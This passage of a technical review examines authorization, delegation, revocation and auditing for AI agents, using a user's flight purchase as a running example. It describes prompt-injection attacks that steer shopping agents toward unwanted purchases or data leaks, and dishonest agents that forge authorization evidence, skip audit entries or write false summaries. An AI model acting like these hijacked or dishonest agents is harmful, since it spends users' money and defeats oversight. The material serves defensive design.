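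| Remedy | Who vouches for an earlier hop | Effect on Chhaya's splice |
|---|---|---|
| Declared actor chain | The authorization servers | Stops it only if a server checks that the two tokens belong together |
| Verified actor chain | The servers and the agents themselves | Stops it unless the attacker has the second agent's key or its help |
| Actor receipts | The issuer that added the actor | Record which server was deceived |
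| Transaction Token | The organization's own token service | None on handovers that took place before the order arrived |

The Transaction Token is the simplest of these for work that stays inside the airline. The agents' own signatures are worth the extra trouble when companies have no strong reason to trust each other's servers, but the airline also needs the limits each agent passed on.

### A hospital claim with a valid tag

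*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tests what happens when a relying party performs only some of these checks. It uses a small system built on Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for sending tasks between agents, to process a made-up medical claim. A reimbursement client starts the request, a patient agent writes the authorization, a hospital agent validates the claim and an insurance agent decides whether to pay. The authorization states a maximum amount, a beneficiary, the coverage, the treatment and the permitted action.

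The researchers ran the same claim in four configurations, each of which added a layer to the last:

| Configuration | What it adds | Median processing time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing beyond the ordinary A2A workflow | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| C1 | A signed description of the direct sender and its context | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| C2 | Evidence of the original authorization and its path | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
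| C3 | A fresh signature by the sender on every request | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

C3 covers the first of the airline's three checks, which is who sent the request. C2 is meant to cover the second. C2's evidence contains a hash of the authorization, the ordered list of participants, a validity period and a random number, with a MAC over all of it. Every component that creates or checks the evidence shares the MAC's secret key.

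The system stores two kinds of random number, one that is new for each forwarded request and one that stays the same for the authorization. The insurer can therefore reject a newly signed request if its authorization has already been used. Alice's "one ticket" permission needs the same protection, because a dishonest booking agent could otherwise sign any number of new orders under it.

Donno and colleagues then tried 15 attacks:

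| Type of attack | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The claimed identity | Rejected by C3 |
| Request | The text, the sender's context, or the authorization evidence | All 3 rejected by C3 |
| Authorization | The amount, beneficiary, coverage, treatment, or action | All 5 rejected by C2 |
| Delegation | An unauthorized agent in the path, or a different destination | Both rejected by C2 |
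| Delegation | An extra permission at one hop | Accepted |
| Freshness | A repeated request | Rejected by C3 |
| Freshness | A repeated or an expired authorization | Both rejected by C2 |

The successful attack added the permission "approve_reimbursement" to those the patient agent had passed to the hospital. The software checked that the expected agents appeared in the expected order and that the path ended at the insurer. It did not compare each hop's permissions with those of the hop before, so it could not enforce the condition Scopeᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Scopeᵢ.

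This test covered only the path checker. In a complete request, an attacker without the shared key could not have made the change, because the MAC would no longer match. The test showed that a check was missing, not that an outsider could get a false claim paid.

The researchers also ran 400 ordinary claims and repeated five of the attacks 100 times each. The system accepted every ordinary claim and rejected every attack. As in Prakash's tests, the repetitions add little, and the researchers caution against using them to estimate how often the system would catch other attacks.

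A separate experiment is more troubling. This time the hospital agent was dishonest, but it had its own signing key and the shared MAC key, both legitimately. It took an authorization for at most 120 euros and went through these steps:

1. It changed the maximum to 9,000 euros and computed a new hash of the authorization.
2. It added its normal entry for the handover to the insurer, which also produced a new MAC over the altered evidence.
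3. It described itself truthfully as the sender and signed a fresh request with its own key.

The request passed every check, including the insurer's application checks. The MAC proved only that someone with the shared key had produced the evidence, but the insurer took it as proof that the patient agent had authorized 9,000 euros. Alice's assistant could likewise forge evidence that she had authorized more than her 400-euro limit if it shared a MAC key with the airline.

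Comparing scopes would not have helped here, because the hospital could rewrite the record of the original limit along with its own. Signatures would not have been enough either, because if the patient agent had signed for 120 euros and the hospital for 9,000, an insurer that never compared the two could still have paid. Donno and colleagues conclude that stronger designs need both evidence that a recipient can trace to the origin and an explicit rule that authority may only shrink. The options they mention include keeping the originator's signature throughout the chain, having each agent sign its own handover, and using narrowable tokens such as macaroons.

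Processing time and data volume are unlikely to be the obstacle. The full configuration had a median processing time of 5.11 milliseconds and sent 3.87 kilobytes of data, though the slowest 5% of runs took more than 13 milliseconds. These times come from one Windows computer and exclude the network, TLS and permanent storage. Public-key signatures for every hop would change the figures somewhat.

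The test setting was also much simpler than Alice's. All four participants had each other's keys from the start, and the researchers did not test how to distribute, replace or revoke them. The first step, from the user to the patient agent, was only a symbolic entry, so it involved no person's signature or consent. Each agent stored used random numbers only in its own running process and would have lost them after a restart. The researchers also did not test two copies of a request arriving at once or several servers sharing the work. A busy airline has to deal with all of these problems, especially to avoid selling Alice more than one ticket.

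The fixed path matters most because it set the participants in advance, which let the insurance agent reject any others. Alice's assistant chose the booking agent on its own, so the airline has no list of expected names to check against. The airline would have to work out from the evidence alone whether the assistant was allowed to make that choice.

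## Stating the action precisely enough to check it

The airline can refuse a 900-euro seat only if it has a price limit to check the order against, and a plain scope such as "tickets:buy" doesn't contain one. OAuth has a more precise format, and Google has designed a payment format in which the final signature covers a single purchase. To compare them, suppose Alice also told her assistant that she wants to fly to Lisbon on December 20.

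### Alice's order in three formats

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, published as RFC 9396, let a client describe the permission it wants as structured data. The request contains one or more objects, and each object has a type that determines its other fields. An airline could define a type for buying tickets, and Alice's order might then look like this:

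```
{
  "type": "ticket_purchase",
  "locations": ["https://airline.example/orders"],
  "actions": ["buy"],
  "destination": "LIS",
  "travel_date": "2026-12-20",
  "quantity": 1,
  "max_total": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "400.00"},
  "buy_before": "2026-12-12T00:00:00Z"
}
```

The first three field names come from the standard, and the airline would have to define the rest. The authorization server shows Alice the details and, if she agrees, puts them in the token. The airline then checks the order against those details.

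An authorization server must refuse a request with a type or field it doesn't recognize, so a misspelled limit causes an error instead of being ignored. Separate objects also let an assistant ask to buy from the airline and read past stays at the hotel, so it no longer has to request four permissions to get the two it needs.

The format doesn't define what the fields mean. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that permission to write may include permission to read in one API but not in another, so there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary requests. This makes it harder to pass authority down a chain, because a server can confirm that 390 euros fits inside 400 only if it is programmed to treat "max_total" as a ceiling. The assistant also has to learn each airline's fields, and RFC 9396 defines no machine-readable description of them. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi,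 2026) proposes one, along with standard errors for requests whose details are insufficient.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses *mandates*, signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. Because Alice will be offline on Thursday, she would approve two "open" mandates on Monday. The checkout mandate, for the airline, lists permitted merchants and items. The payment mandate, for the company that holds her card details, contains her budget. On Thursday the assistant would add "closed" mandates for a specific purchase. If Alice were online, she could approve the closed mandates herself.

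The table shows what would happen to four wrong orders. In the last column, Alice has personally approved one daytime flight to Lisbon at 380 euros.

| Wrong order | Plain scope | Rich request | Open mandates | Closed mandates approved by Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business class for 900 euros | Accepted | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| A ticket to Madrid for 380 euros | Accepted | Refused | Refused if the mandate limits the flights | Refused |
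| A second ticket to Lisbon for 380 euros | Accepted | Accepted unless the airline keeps count | Accepted unless someone keeps count | Refused |
| An overnight flight to Lisbon with two stops for 399 euros | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted if the mandate allows that flight | Refused |

The overnight flight meets every condition Alice wrote down. She can rule it out by approving the exact purchase herself, but then she has to be online on Thursday and read the details, so the assistant saves her only the work of searching.

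Open mandates fit some goods better than others because AP2's constraint on items lists the IDs of acceptable products. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a pair of shoes in either of two colors. An airline sells many combinations of flight and fare and may add more before Thursday, so Alice's phone would have to list every acceptable one or leave the constraint out. AP2 allows new kinds of constraint, so airlines could define one for destinations and dates. A merchant that isn't sure it can meet an open request can also require the user to come back and confirm.

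### Tying a mandate to one purchase

Google released AP2 in 2025, and version 0.2 added purchases in the user's absence in April 2026. Standards work continues at the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, Alice's purchase would go like this:

1. On Monday the assistant drafts the two open mandates, and an app on Alice's phone shows them to her. AP2 calls the app a *trusted surface* and forbids it to use a language model. Alice approves with a fingerprint, and the app signs the mandates. Both contain the assistant's public key, so another agent can't use them.
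2. On Thursday the assistant picks a flight. The airline returns a signed checkout document with the flight and the price, 380 euros.
3. The assistant writes the two closed mandates, puts a hash of the checkout document in both, and signs them with its own key.
4. The company that holds Alice's card details checks the closed payment mandate against the open one and returns a payment credential.
5. The airline confirms that the hash in the checkout mandate matches the document it signed and that the purchase meets Alice's constraints. Its payment processor confirms that the payment credential belongs to the same checkout.
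6. The airline and the processor return signed receipts.

If the airline tries to charge 580 euros, the checkout document with that price has a different hash, which matches neither mandate. Because both mandates contain the same hash, a dishonest agent also can't use the approval for one cart to pay for another. AP2 requires these checks to run in deterministic code, even at a company that uses a language model to talk to agents.

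The company that provides Alice's agent may sign the open mandates with its own key instead of hers if the airline lists the company as a trusted provider. The airline then relies on the company for evidence of Alice's consent, much as it relies on an authorization server in OAuth.

The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. The booking agent could still find a flight and obtain the checkout document, but the travel assistant would have to sign the closed mandates, because Alice's open mandates contain only the assistant's key.

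*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol as a way to authenticate agents to merchants. Visa built it on the same foundation as Web Bot Auth. An airline can use the protocol to tell a recognized shopping agent from an unknown bot, but the airline still needs something like a mandate to find out whether Alice wanted this ticket.

### Valid mandates for unwanted purchases

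An attacker can replay a mandate like any other signed order. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi et al., 2026) reviews earlier work on this problem in version 0.1 of AP2, where an attacker could reuse a mandate or attach it to a different context undetected. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) proposes that the verifier compare the mandate with the context of the current request and mark the mandate as used when accepting it, so that two copies arriving together can't both succeed.

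Version 0.2 added its own defenses. One rule forbids a shopping agent from presenting another open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. But this rule depends on the agent's compliance, and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. If Alice had allowed two airlines, a misled assistant could ignore the rule and buy a 380-euro ticket from each, and neither airline would see anything wrong.

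Aviv and colleagues therefore require verifiers to reject reused closed mandates, and to accept several purchases under one open mandate only if the mandate permits them and the total stays within its limits. In Alice's case, the company that holds her card details can best check this, because it must approve both payments.

Keeping count doesn't help if the assistant chooses the wrong product. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested hidden instructions on a shopping agent that used AP2. The attacks changed how the agent ranked products and made it leak user data, even though the mandates had valid signatures. A dishonest travel site could similarly lead Alice's assistant to rank the 399-euro overnight flight first and then sign a valid closed mandate for it.

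Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight as high-risk in at least one of the five setups they considered. They had no complete public deployment to attack, so they built a test system and demonstrated all eight there. In their analysis, mandates protect the details of a transaction after signing, but not the messages, catalog entries and tool results that shaped it.

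### Reserving the money first

Limits on individual tokens still let Alice's ten booking agents spend 4,000 euros between them. Blackburn and colleagues, who work for the identity company ChainIT, propose a protocol that would prevent this. In their design, a grant is evidence of what somebody once allowed, and the agent needs a new credential for every payment:

1. The agent proposes a payment. The system writes the details in a fixed format, including the payee, amount, currency and fees, and hashes them.
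2. The system checks that the principal still has the authority in question, that the agent's grant is still in force, and that the payment is within its limits.
3. A ledger sets aside the amount from the remaining budget.
4. If the payment exceeds what the agent may do alone, a person with the right authority has to approve that exact hash. The system then repeats its checks.
5. The system issues a credential for this one payment, tied to the agent's current key and valid for seconds or minutes.
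6. Software at the bank or payment service recomputes the hash from the actual instruction. If it matches, the software uses up the credential and submits the payment.

In their example, a company's purchasing agent may spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a month. When only $5,000 of the month's budget remains, two requests for $4,000 arrive at the same time. Both could pass if the system only compared each with the balance. Because the ledger handles them one after the other, the first reservation leaves $1,000 and the second request fails. Similarly, one of Alice's ten booking agents could reserve 380 euros, leaving 20 euros for the other nine.

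The protocol also covers a connection that drops after the software may have submitted a payment. The software has to find out what happened before it tries again, since otherwise it could pay twice.

This solves the counting problem, but every payment then has to go through the same ledger. A ledger outage would stop purchases that an airline could otherwise approve from a signed token alone. Banks and card networks also don't generally accept such credentials, so each payment system would need an adapter. The paper describes a design and reports no experiments. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that the design can't protect an authorized person who is deceived about what a payment is for, or stop a compromised agent that can still use its key.

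### Keeping the decision outside the model

If a language model decides whether an action is permitted, someone who misleads the model can change that decision. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) therefore proposes a standard under which even an attacker who controls everything the model outputs cannot exceed the authority the user delegated.

Dantuluri and Sundi compared this standard with MCP's authorization rules and three popular agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen). The frameworks had no authorization by default, so a hijacked agent's tool calls would run unless the developer had added a check. MCP's rules covered some of the requirements but did not narrow authority from one agent to the next. They tested only LangGraph and inspected the code or specification for the others.

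Their solution puts a broker between the agents and the tools. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token that covers only the subtask and works only for the receiving agent. Before each tool call, the broker checks the token's signature, whether anyone has revoked it, which agent is presenting it, and whether it covers the action. The broker doesn't call a model, and each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

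The broker resisted 11 attacks on its design and rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, a hijacked sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 of the 8,100 possible actions, compared with all 8,100 when the agents shared one unrestricted token. The size of that difference depends mostly on how large Dantuluri and Sundi made the simulated system. The more useful result is that adding tools doesn't give a hijacked agent more power.

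The evidence is still thin. The tests used abstract pairs of a tool and a resource as actions, and did not include a live language model. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code. The broker also depends on sound workload identities. In one test, an attacker who could present the victim's identity successfully used a stolen token.

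Dantuluri and Sundi report that the broker blocks the confused deputy attack, but it can block only misuse that falls outside the token's limits. If an email leads the assistant to book the overnight flight for 399 euros, the broker allows the purchase because the token covers it.

### Permitted actions with a forbidden result

Suppose the assistant is allowed to read Alice's passport details, which it needs for bookings, and to send messages to travel companies. Hidden instructions on a hotel's website tell it to send her passport number to the hotel. The assistant has permission both to read the number and to message the hotel, so a broker that judges each call separately would allow both.

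Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a gateway that records what agents have done during a session and checks each new action against that history. A scope in this design has four parts: the permitted resources *R*, the permitted types of action *A*, the permitted classes of data *D*, and a set *X* of pairs of action types that may not both occur in a session. When an agent delegates, the gateway combines its scope with that of the receiving agent's role:

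S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Each link in the chain can only remove permissions and add prohibitions. If *X* contains the pair "read private data" and "send outside", the gateway allows whichever the assistant attempts first and refuses the other. An attacker could try to get around this by having the passport number copied to a file and the file sent to a colleague's account, so the gateway can also prohibit longer sequences.

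Each session has budgets as well, including one for irreversible actions. With a budget of one, the assistant couldn't buy Alice a second ticket. In all, the gateway makes six checks before an action:

- The agent has a verified identity in the chain.
- The action is within scope and budget, and doesn't complete a forbidden combination.
- The request belongs to this task and the current policy.
- A high-impact action has a single-use approval.
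- The gateway can record the action.
- The action fits the task that the user declared at the start.

Muruaga proves that the history check works if the gateway considers actions one at a time and if, for every forbidden result, *X* contains at least one pair of actions that the result requires. To reach a forbidden result, the agent would have to perform both actions in such a pair, but when it attempted the second, the gateway would have recorded the first and would refuse. The hard part is therefore writing a complete *X*.

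Muruaga tested the design on three public collections of attacks, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. In all three tests, Muruaga assumed that the attacker had already fooled the model, so the results don't depend on how well a particular model resists manipulation. In AgentDojo, for example, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one.

| Benchmark | Kind of attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
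|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo | Sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Deleting things | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Changing things, such as calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | Stealthy attacks | 100% | 30.0% |
| Agent Security Bench | Disruptive attacks | 100% | 0% |

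The zeros depend on the rules Muruaga wrote for each setting. When Muruaga removed a single pair from *X* in the InjecAgent test, 39.9% of the data thefts succeeded. The stealthy attacks that got through in Agent Security Bench used two types of tool that were meant to send data out, but that the test had labeled as writing data. The inserted attacks also didn't adapt to the gateway's refusals. Muruaga tried more adaptive attacks separately, but designed them alone instead of having outsiders do it.

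The 60.4% is closest to Alice's problem. The attacks that remained each took a single action within the agent's scope, and the gateway doesn't check details such as price. The gateway could therefore let the assistant buy the 900-euro seat, unless the purchase's impact score was high enough to require approval. A mandate would catch the price but wouldn't record that the assistant had read her passport details. An airline can check the mandate, but the history check has to run where the agent's tool calls pass through, usually at the company that operates the agent.

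The gateway also blocks useful work. In 949 combinations of a task and an attack, agents completed the user's task 13.9 percentage points less often under the strict settings. The loss fell to 8.6 points when a simulated person approved high-impact actions. Some legitimate tasks need a forbidden pair. For example, the assistant may have to read Alice's passport number and send it to the airline. A user's declared task can lift the prohibition on a pair before the session starts, but the prohibition then gives no protection during that session.

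The history also ends with the session. An assistant that reads the passport details on Monday and sends them in a new session on Thursday gets past the check. Alice's order runs for most of a week, so the operator would have to keep one session open or carry the history over to each new one.

### Who writes the limits, and who reads them

Somebody has to turn Alice's sentence into fields, constraints and forbidden pairs. South and colleagues suggested having a language model translate it and the user approve the result. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys other methods. Conseca derives the rules only from context designated as trusted, which should keep a malicious web page from influencing them. MiniScope selects the permissions that a proposed plan requires. Other systems use a user's preferences to predict what they would allow.

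These methods are all hard to apply because an agent often discovers what it needs only along the way. On Monday nobody knows which booking agent, website or seat-selection tool Alice's assistant will use. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, consider it infeasible to list every action an agent may take. They would instead limit the resources the agent can reach and reuse the access rules that already apply to its user. Such rules are easier to write but less exact. If the assistant inherits Alice's access to her airline account, it may be able to cancel her other trips.

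Precise limits also take time to read. If Alice's assistant takes 40 consequential actions a week and she spends 30 seconds checking each, she spends 20 minutes a week on approvals. At 400 actions, she would spend more than three hours, and prompt fatigue, also called approval fatigue, would probably set in. Cryptography doesn't solve this, because Alice's signature is just as valid when she hasn't read the request, and the airline can't tell whether she has. Muruaga's simulated approvals don't show whether a tired person would have noticed an attack.

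Zhou and Zhang describe several ways to ask users for approval less often. Prudentia includes the policies in the agent's planning, so the agent can avoid steps that would need approval. Janus applies the user's standing rules first and passes only the remaining calls to an assistant that can consult the user. Blackburn and colleagues let an agent act alone within set limits and call in a person for exceptions, such as a new payee or an irreversible payment. They argue that confirming every transaction would defeat the purpose of delegating.

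For a purchase like Alice's, one careful approval on Monday is probably better than a series of quick ones later. The screen could show "Lisbon, December 20, one ticket, at most 400 euros including taxes, buy by Friday", and software could enforce every item without her. She could also add "no overnight flights". But she might approve a list of thirty such conditions without reading it, so the list has to be short, and some flights that meet its conditions but that she doesn't want will get through. With the limits above and a reliable count of purchases, the most she can lose that way is 400 euros. For a transfer of her savings, the possible loss is large enough to justify asking her to approve the exact amount and recipient.

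## Withdrawing authority, keeping evidence and protecting privacy

Alice may also change her mind. Suppose the authorization server gives her assistant a 60-minute token at noon on Thursday. At 12:05 she comes back online, learns that her trip is off, and cancels the grant. The server can then refuse to issue more tokens. But the airline checks tokens without contacting the server, and this one has a valid signature and doesn't expire until 13:00. The assistant can therefore buy the ticket for the next 55 minutes, unless the airline checks with the server that the grant is still valid.

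### How long a canceled token keeps working

With one-minute tokens, the assistant could use a canceled grant for at most a minute, but it would need 60 tokens an hour to keep its access. If all 10,000 of its users had active grants, the server's load would rise from 2.8 tokens a second to 167, or 14.4 million a day. The physics grid's server that issued 900 a second could handle that load. Outages are a bigger problem. If hourly tokens expire at evenly spread times, about five out of six agents can work through a ten-minute outage without needing to renew, but with one-minute tokens, all of them stop. An agent that buys a single ticket can avoid most of these problems by requesting its token just before it places the order.

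Alternatively, the airline can check each token with the authorization server as it arrives, which OAuth calls token introspection. A cancellation then takes effect with the next order. This adds a network round trip to every order, and the server's operator can see when and where Alice's agent uses its tokens. If the server doesn't respond, the airline has to choose between refusing orders with valid tokens and accepting orders with canceled ones. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, recommend refusing. They also point out that no check entirely removes the race between an order and a cancellation. Alice may cancel while the airline is issuing the ticket, so somebody has to decide beforehand whether an order in progress goes through.

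A shared revocation list needs fewer messages. The issuer publishes a list of the credentials it has canceled, and relying parties download it every few minutes. The IETF's draft Token Status List gives each token a position in a string of bits, so the status of a million tokens can fit into 125 kilobytes before compression. The issuer can't tell from a download which token the airline is checking.

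| Method | How long Alice's canceled token still works | Work for the issuer | If the issuer is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, checked locally | 55 minutes | One token an hour | The agent continues until its token expires |
| One-minute token, checked locally | Up to 1 minute | 60 tokens an hour | The agent stops within a minute |
| Online check of every order | Not at all, apart from the race | One answer per order | The airline refuses orders or takes a risk |
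| List downloaded every 5 minutes | Up to 5 minutes | One list for everybody | The airline works from an aging list |

An online revocation check or a token requested just before the purchase is worth the trouble for a ticket order, but a five-minute-old revocation list is good enough for fare searches.

Relying parties have long used both online checks and lists to learn whether a web certificate has been revoked, and they can end up depending on very few servers. Kutscher (2026), in *IRTF at IETF-127 in San Francisco*, describes a study in which Protick Bhowmick and colleagues traced 62% of the revocation responses in their sample to one content delivery network. They propose that certification authorities publish revocation data in signed records of the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory. In their evaluation, the DNS servers that look up names for users could answer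 99.8% of checks without contacting the authority. That would help during an outage, though a DNS server's saved copy can be out of date.

### Ending the connection doesn't end the grant

If the airline closes the assistant's TLS connection, both sides discard that connection's traffic keys. The assistant still has the token and its private key, so it can open another connection and continue.

The opposite failure, which is easier to miss, can occur when a server checks a grant only during the handshake and keeps accepting orders over that connection after Alice has canceled it. Bucci and Lu warn about any system that evaluates authority only when a session starts. The airline has to check the grant again for each order. Proxy certificates had no revocation mechanism, so the airline would have had no revocation status to check.

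Revoking the assistant's TLS certificate is too blunt because it would cut off all 10,000 users. It also may not work, since an airline that accepts certificate-bound tokens doesn't need to check who issued the certificate.

### Reaching agents further down the chain

The booking agent now has its own credential. If it must present every grant in the chain, as in UCAN, the airline only needs to know that Alice canceled her grant, because the chain fails without it. If the booking agent got a separate token through an exchange, the server must record that the token came from Alice's grant and cancel the token when she cancels the grant.

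Deciding who should lose authority is harder when an agent has more than one source of it. Suppose Norda Ltd has a travel assistant and an event planner, and each authorizes the same booking agent to make purchases using Norda's account. The booking agent authorizes a seat-selection agent at another company. Norda then withdraws the travel assistant's delegation to the booking agent.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat this as a graph in which each agent is a point and each delegation is an arrow. An agent has authority as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from the root, here Norda. If Norda withdraws the delegation *e* from the graph *G*, the agents that lose authority are

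lost(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

where *reach* is the set of agents that some path connects to the root, and the backslash means "except for". Here the set is empty, because the event planner's path survives. A rule that cancels everything below the withdrawn delegation would wrongly stop both the booking agent and the seat-selection agent.

If Norda withdraws both delegations at once, both agents should lose their authority. Software that works out the effect of each withdrawal separately and combines the results removes neither agent, because neither withdrawal removes an agent by itself. In tests on random graphs, this method missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. A cancellation that covers only the agents in one company's records is also incomplete, because the seat-selection agent at the other company keeps its authority.

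Liu and colleagues replayed 1,960 withdrawals of authority on workflows built with LangGraph, a toolkit for multi-agent software. Canceling everything downstream was right in 35.7% of cases. Canceling only within one company was right in 49.0%, but failed in all 880 cases where an agent at another company should have lost authority. VERA's perfect score follows from its definition of the right answer, and the researchers chose the workflows. The results therefore show that simple rules can fail badly, but do not measure how often they fail in practice.

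A relying party can check VERA's answer without asking a central service. The company behind each delegating agent signs the delegation, and the company behind the receiving agent signs a complete list of the delegations it has accepted. Without that list, somebody could stop an agent by hiding the path that still authorizes it. Checking a withdrawal in a graph of 2,000 agents took about half a second, but the relying party does this when the withdrawal arrives, not for each order.

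The rule that one surviving path is enough doesn't suit every withdrawal. If an attacker has stolen the booking agent's key, Norda wants to close every path to it. Each permission also needs its own graph, because otherwise Bob's grant to the same booking agent could preserve its authority over Alice's money after she withdraws it.

VERA specifies who should lose authority but doesn't deliver the news. Until a withdrawal arrives, an airline carries on as before, and Liu and colleagues suggest budgeting for

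v × (TTL + δ)

operations in the meantime, where *v* is the agent's rate of operations, *TTL* is the credential's lifetime and *δ* is the delivery delay. At 12 requests a minute, a 60-minute lifetime and a five-minute delay allow 780 requests after the withdrawal. A one-minute lifetime and a five-second delay allow 13.

Even a prompt withdrawal doesn't undo what an agent has already done. Zhou and Zhang note that a saved result can remain after access to its source ends, and that a queued message can remain after its approval ends. Canceling the booking agent's grant doesn't delete its copy of Alice's passport number.

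### What an auditor can prove

Suppose Alice gets a bill for a business-class ticket that she can't return. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes almost the same case. A user asks their agent for a cheap flight, the request passes through the agents of a booking agency and an airline, and the user can't find out which of the three agents was at fault.

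An ordinary log doesn't settle this, because the company that keeps it could have changed it. A delegation that Alice signed is better evidence, since an auditor can check it with her public key without trusting any of the companies.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Airline's TLS log | Which key connected, and when | What the agent ordered, and for whom |
| Authorization server's token log | Which agent got a token for Alice, and with what scope | What Alice saw before she agreed, and what the agent did with the token |
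| Delegation signed by Alice | Her key approved these limits for this agent | Whether she read them, and whether the agent obeyed |
| Order signed by the booking agent | Its key sent this order at this price | Whether Alice wanted it |

Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, proposes a format for such evidence called Human Delegation Provenance. When Alice starts a task, the issuer (the software or service through which she authorizes it) signs a token. This contains an identifier for her, a plain-language description of the task, limits such as permitted tools, a session number and an expiry time. Each agent that passes the task on adds a "hop" with its name, the time and a summary of its action. The signature on hop *n* covers

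[root signature, hop 1, …, hop n−1, hop n]

where the root signature is the issuer's original one and the earlier hops include their own signatures. Nobody can alter a hop or remove one from the middle without invalidating those that follow. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session number can check the token offline.

In version 0.1, however, the issuer's key signs every hop. A hop is therefore evidence that the issuer recorded the booking agent's involvement, but not that the booking agent agreed to it. Agents at different companies must also either ask the issuer for each signature or share its private key, and an agent with that key could forge an authorization from Alice. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in version 0.2.

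A dishonest agent can also make the record incomplete or false. It can act without adding a hop, which an auditor will notice only by comparing the token with another record of the action. It can describe a purchase as a fare search, and Dalugoda acknowledges that the protocol can't detect a false summary. It can also cut off the most recent hops. Each signature covers only what came before it, so the shortened chain still verifies and passes the check for gaps in the numbering.

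*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) gives the signing key to the user, Alice. Before the agent starts, her phone signs a receipt containing the permitted operations, any prohibitions, a time window, and the instructions the operator says it will give the agent. An append-only log records the receipt's hash with a trusted timestamp, and the agent may not act until the log confirms the entry. If the operator later changes the instructions, their hash no longer matches the receipt. The signed receipt stops the operator from claiming afterwards that Alice agreed to something else, and it also proves that her key signed.

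Each log entry contains a hash of the previous one, which exposes deleted entries but not actions the agent never logged. The agent also runs the checks itself, and Nelson notes that a compromised agent could get a positive answer and then ignore the limits. The draft proposes running the agent in protected hardware and having the operating system block anything outside the receipt's scope, which is a lot of setup for buying a plane ticket. The draft's May 2026 revision expired on November 4.

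The two designs differ sharply on withdrawal. Human Delegation Provenance has no registry of cancellations, so Alice has to wait for a token to expire, by default after 24 hours. In Nelson's design, she can cancel a receipt by signing a cancellation and publishing it in the log, but she needs the same key that signed the receipt. If her phone were stolen, she might need to cancel but no longer have the key. She can choose whether the cancellation extends down the chain, and if it covers only the assistant's receipt, the booking agent's stays valid. The design also lets software check a saved copy of the cancellations, by default up to an hour old in regulated settings, which brings back the delay Alice faced at 12:05.

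The best protection against omissions is a second record, kept by someone with different interests. In the architecture that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose, the user's software records what she asked for and approved, each agent records its actions and delegations, and each service records the requests it received. Other records track every permission change, and a shared trace identifier connects them all. An auditor could compare Alice's approval, the assistant's delegation and the airline's record of the order, and look for the first place they differ. The permission records would also show whether she withdrew permission before or after the purchase.

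An independent log can add proof that a record existed at a certain time, but not that the record is true. Even an honest server may have signed a spliced history. Kühlewind and Birkholz also concede that their architecture can't handle a service that refuses to keep records, or companies that all collude.

### What the same records give away

The companies can use the same trace identifier as an auditor to connect these records. If an airline, a hotel and a clinic in Lisbon all receive it, they can compare records and work out that Alice is traveling for treatment.

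Delegation records can also reveal more than ordinary browsing does. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, compares a list of airline websites that a person visited with the instructions they gave an agent. The instructions might mention a medical condition, a budget, and a job interview that the person's employer mustn't find out about. Even a simple limit such as "at most 400 euros" tells an airline what Alice is willing to pay, and may make it less inclined to offer her the seat for 380.

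Removing the content protects privacy only partly. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that the chain still shows who took part earlier and roughly how large the job was. A log entry that contains only a hash still shows that an interaction took place, and when.

Flanagan reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. A joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed whether OAuth's client identifiers refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. Another session, on Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT), was held in a format the IETF uses to explore whether a subject needs a working group. The IETF had declined an earlier request for this session, Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), in July. The November agenda gave Kühlewind ten minutes to present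 the architecture under two headings, "Logging vs Auditing" and "Privacy & Scope", and set aside half an hour for open discussion of the scope and charter. It ruled out presentations of draft solutions.

Flanagan's own concern after the meeting is that services trying to establish trust in an agent may exchange enough information to track its user from one service to the next. Standards groups have spent years trying to limit the same kind of tracking on the web.

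### Showing less

An authorization server can make tracking harder by giving each service a different identifier for Alice, for example

identifier = MAC(server's secret key, "alice" and the service's name)

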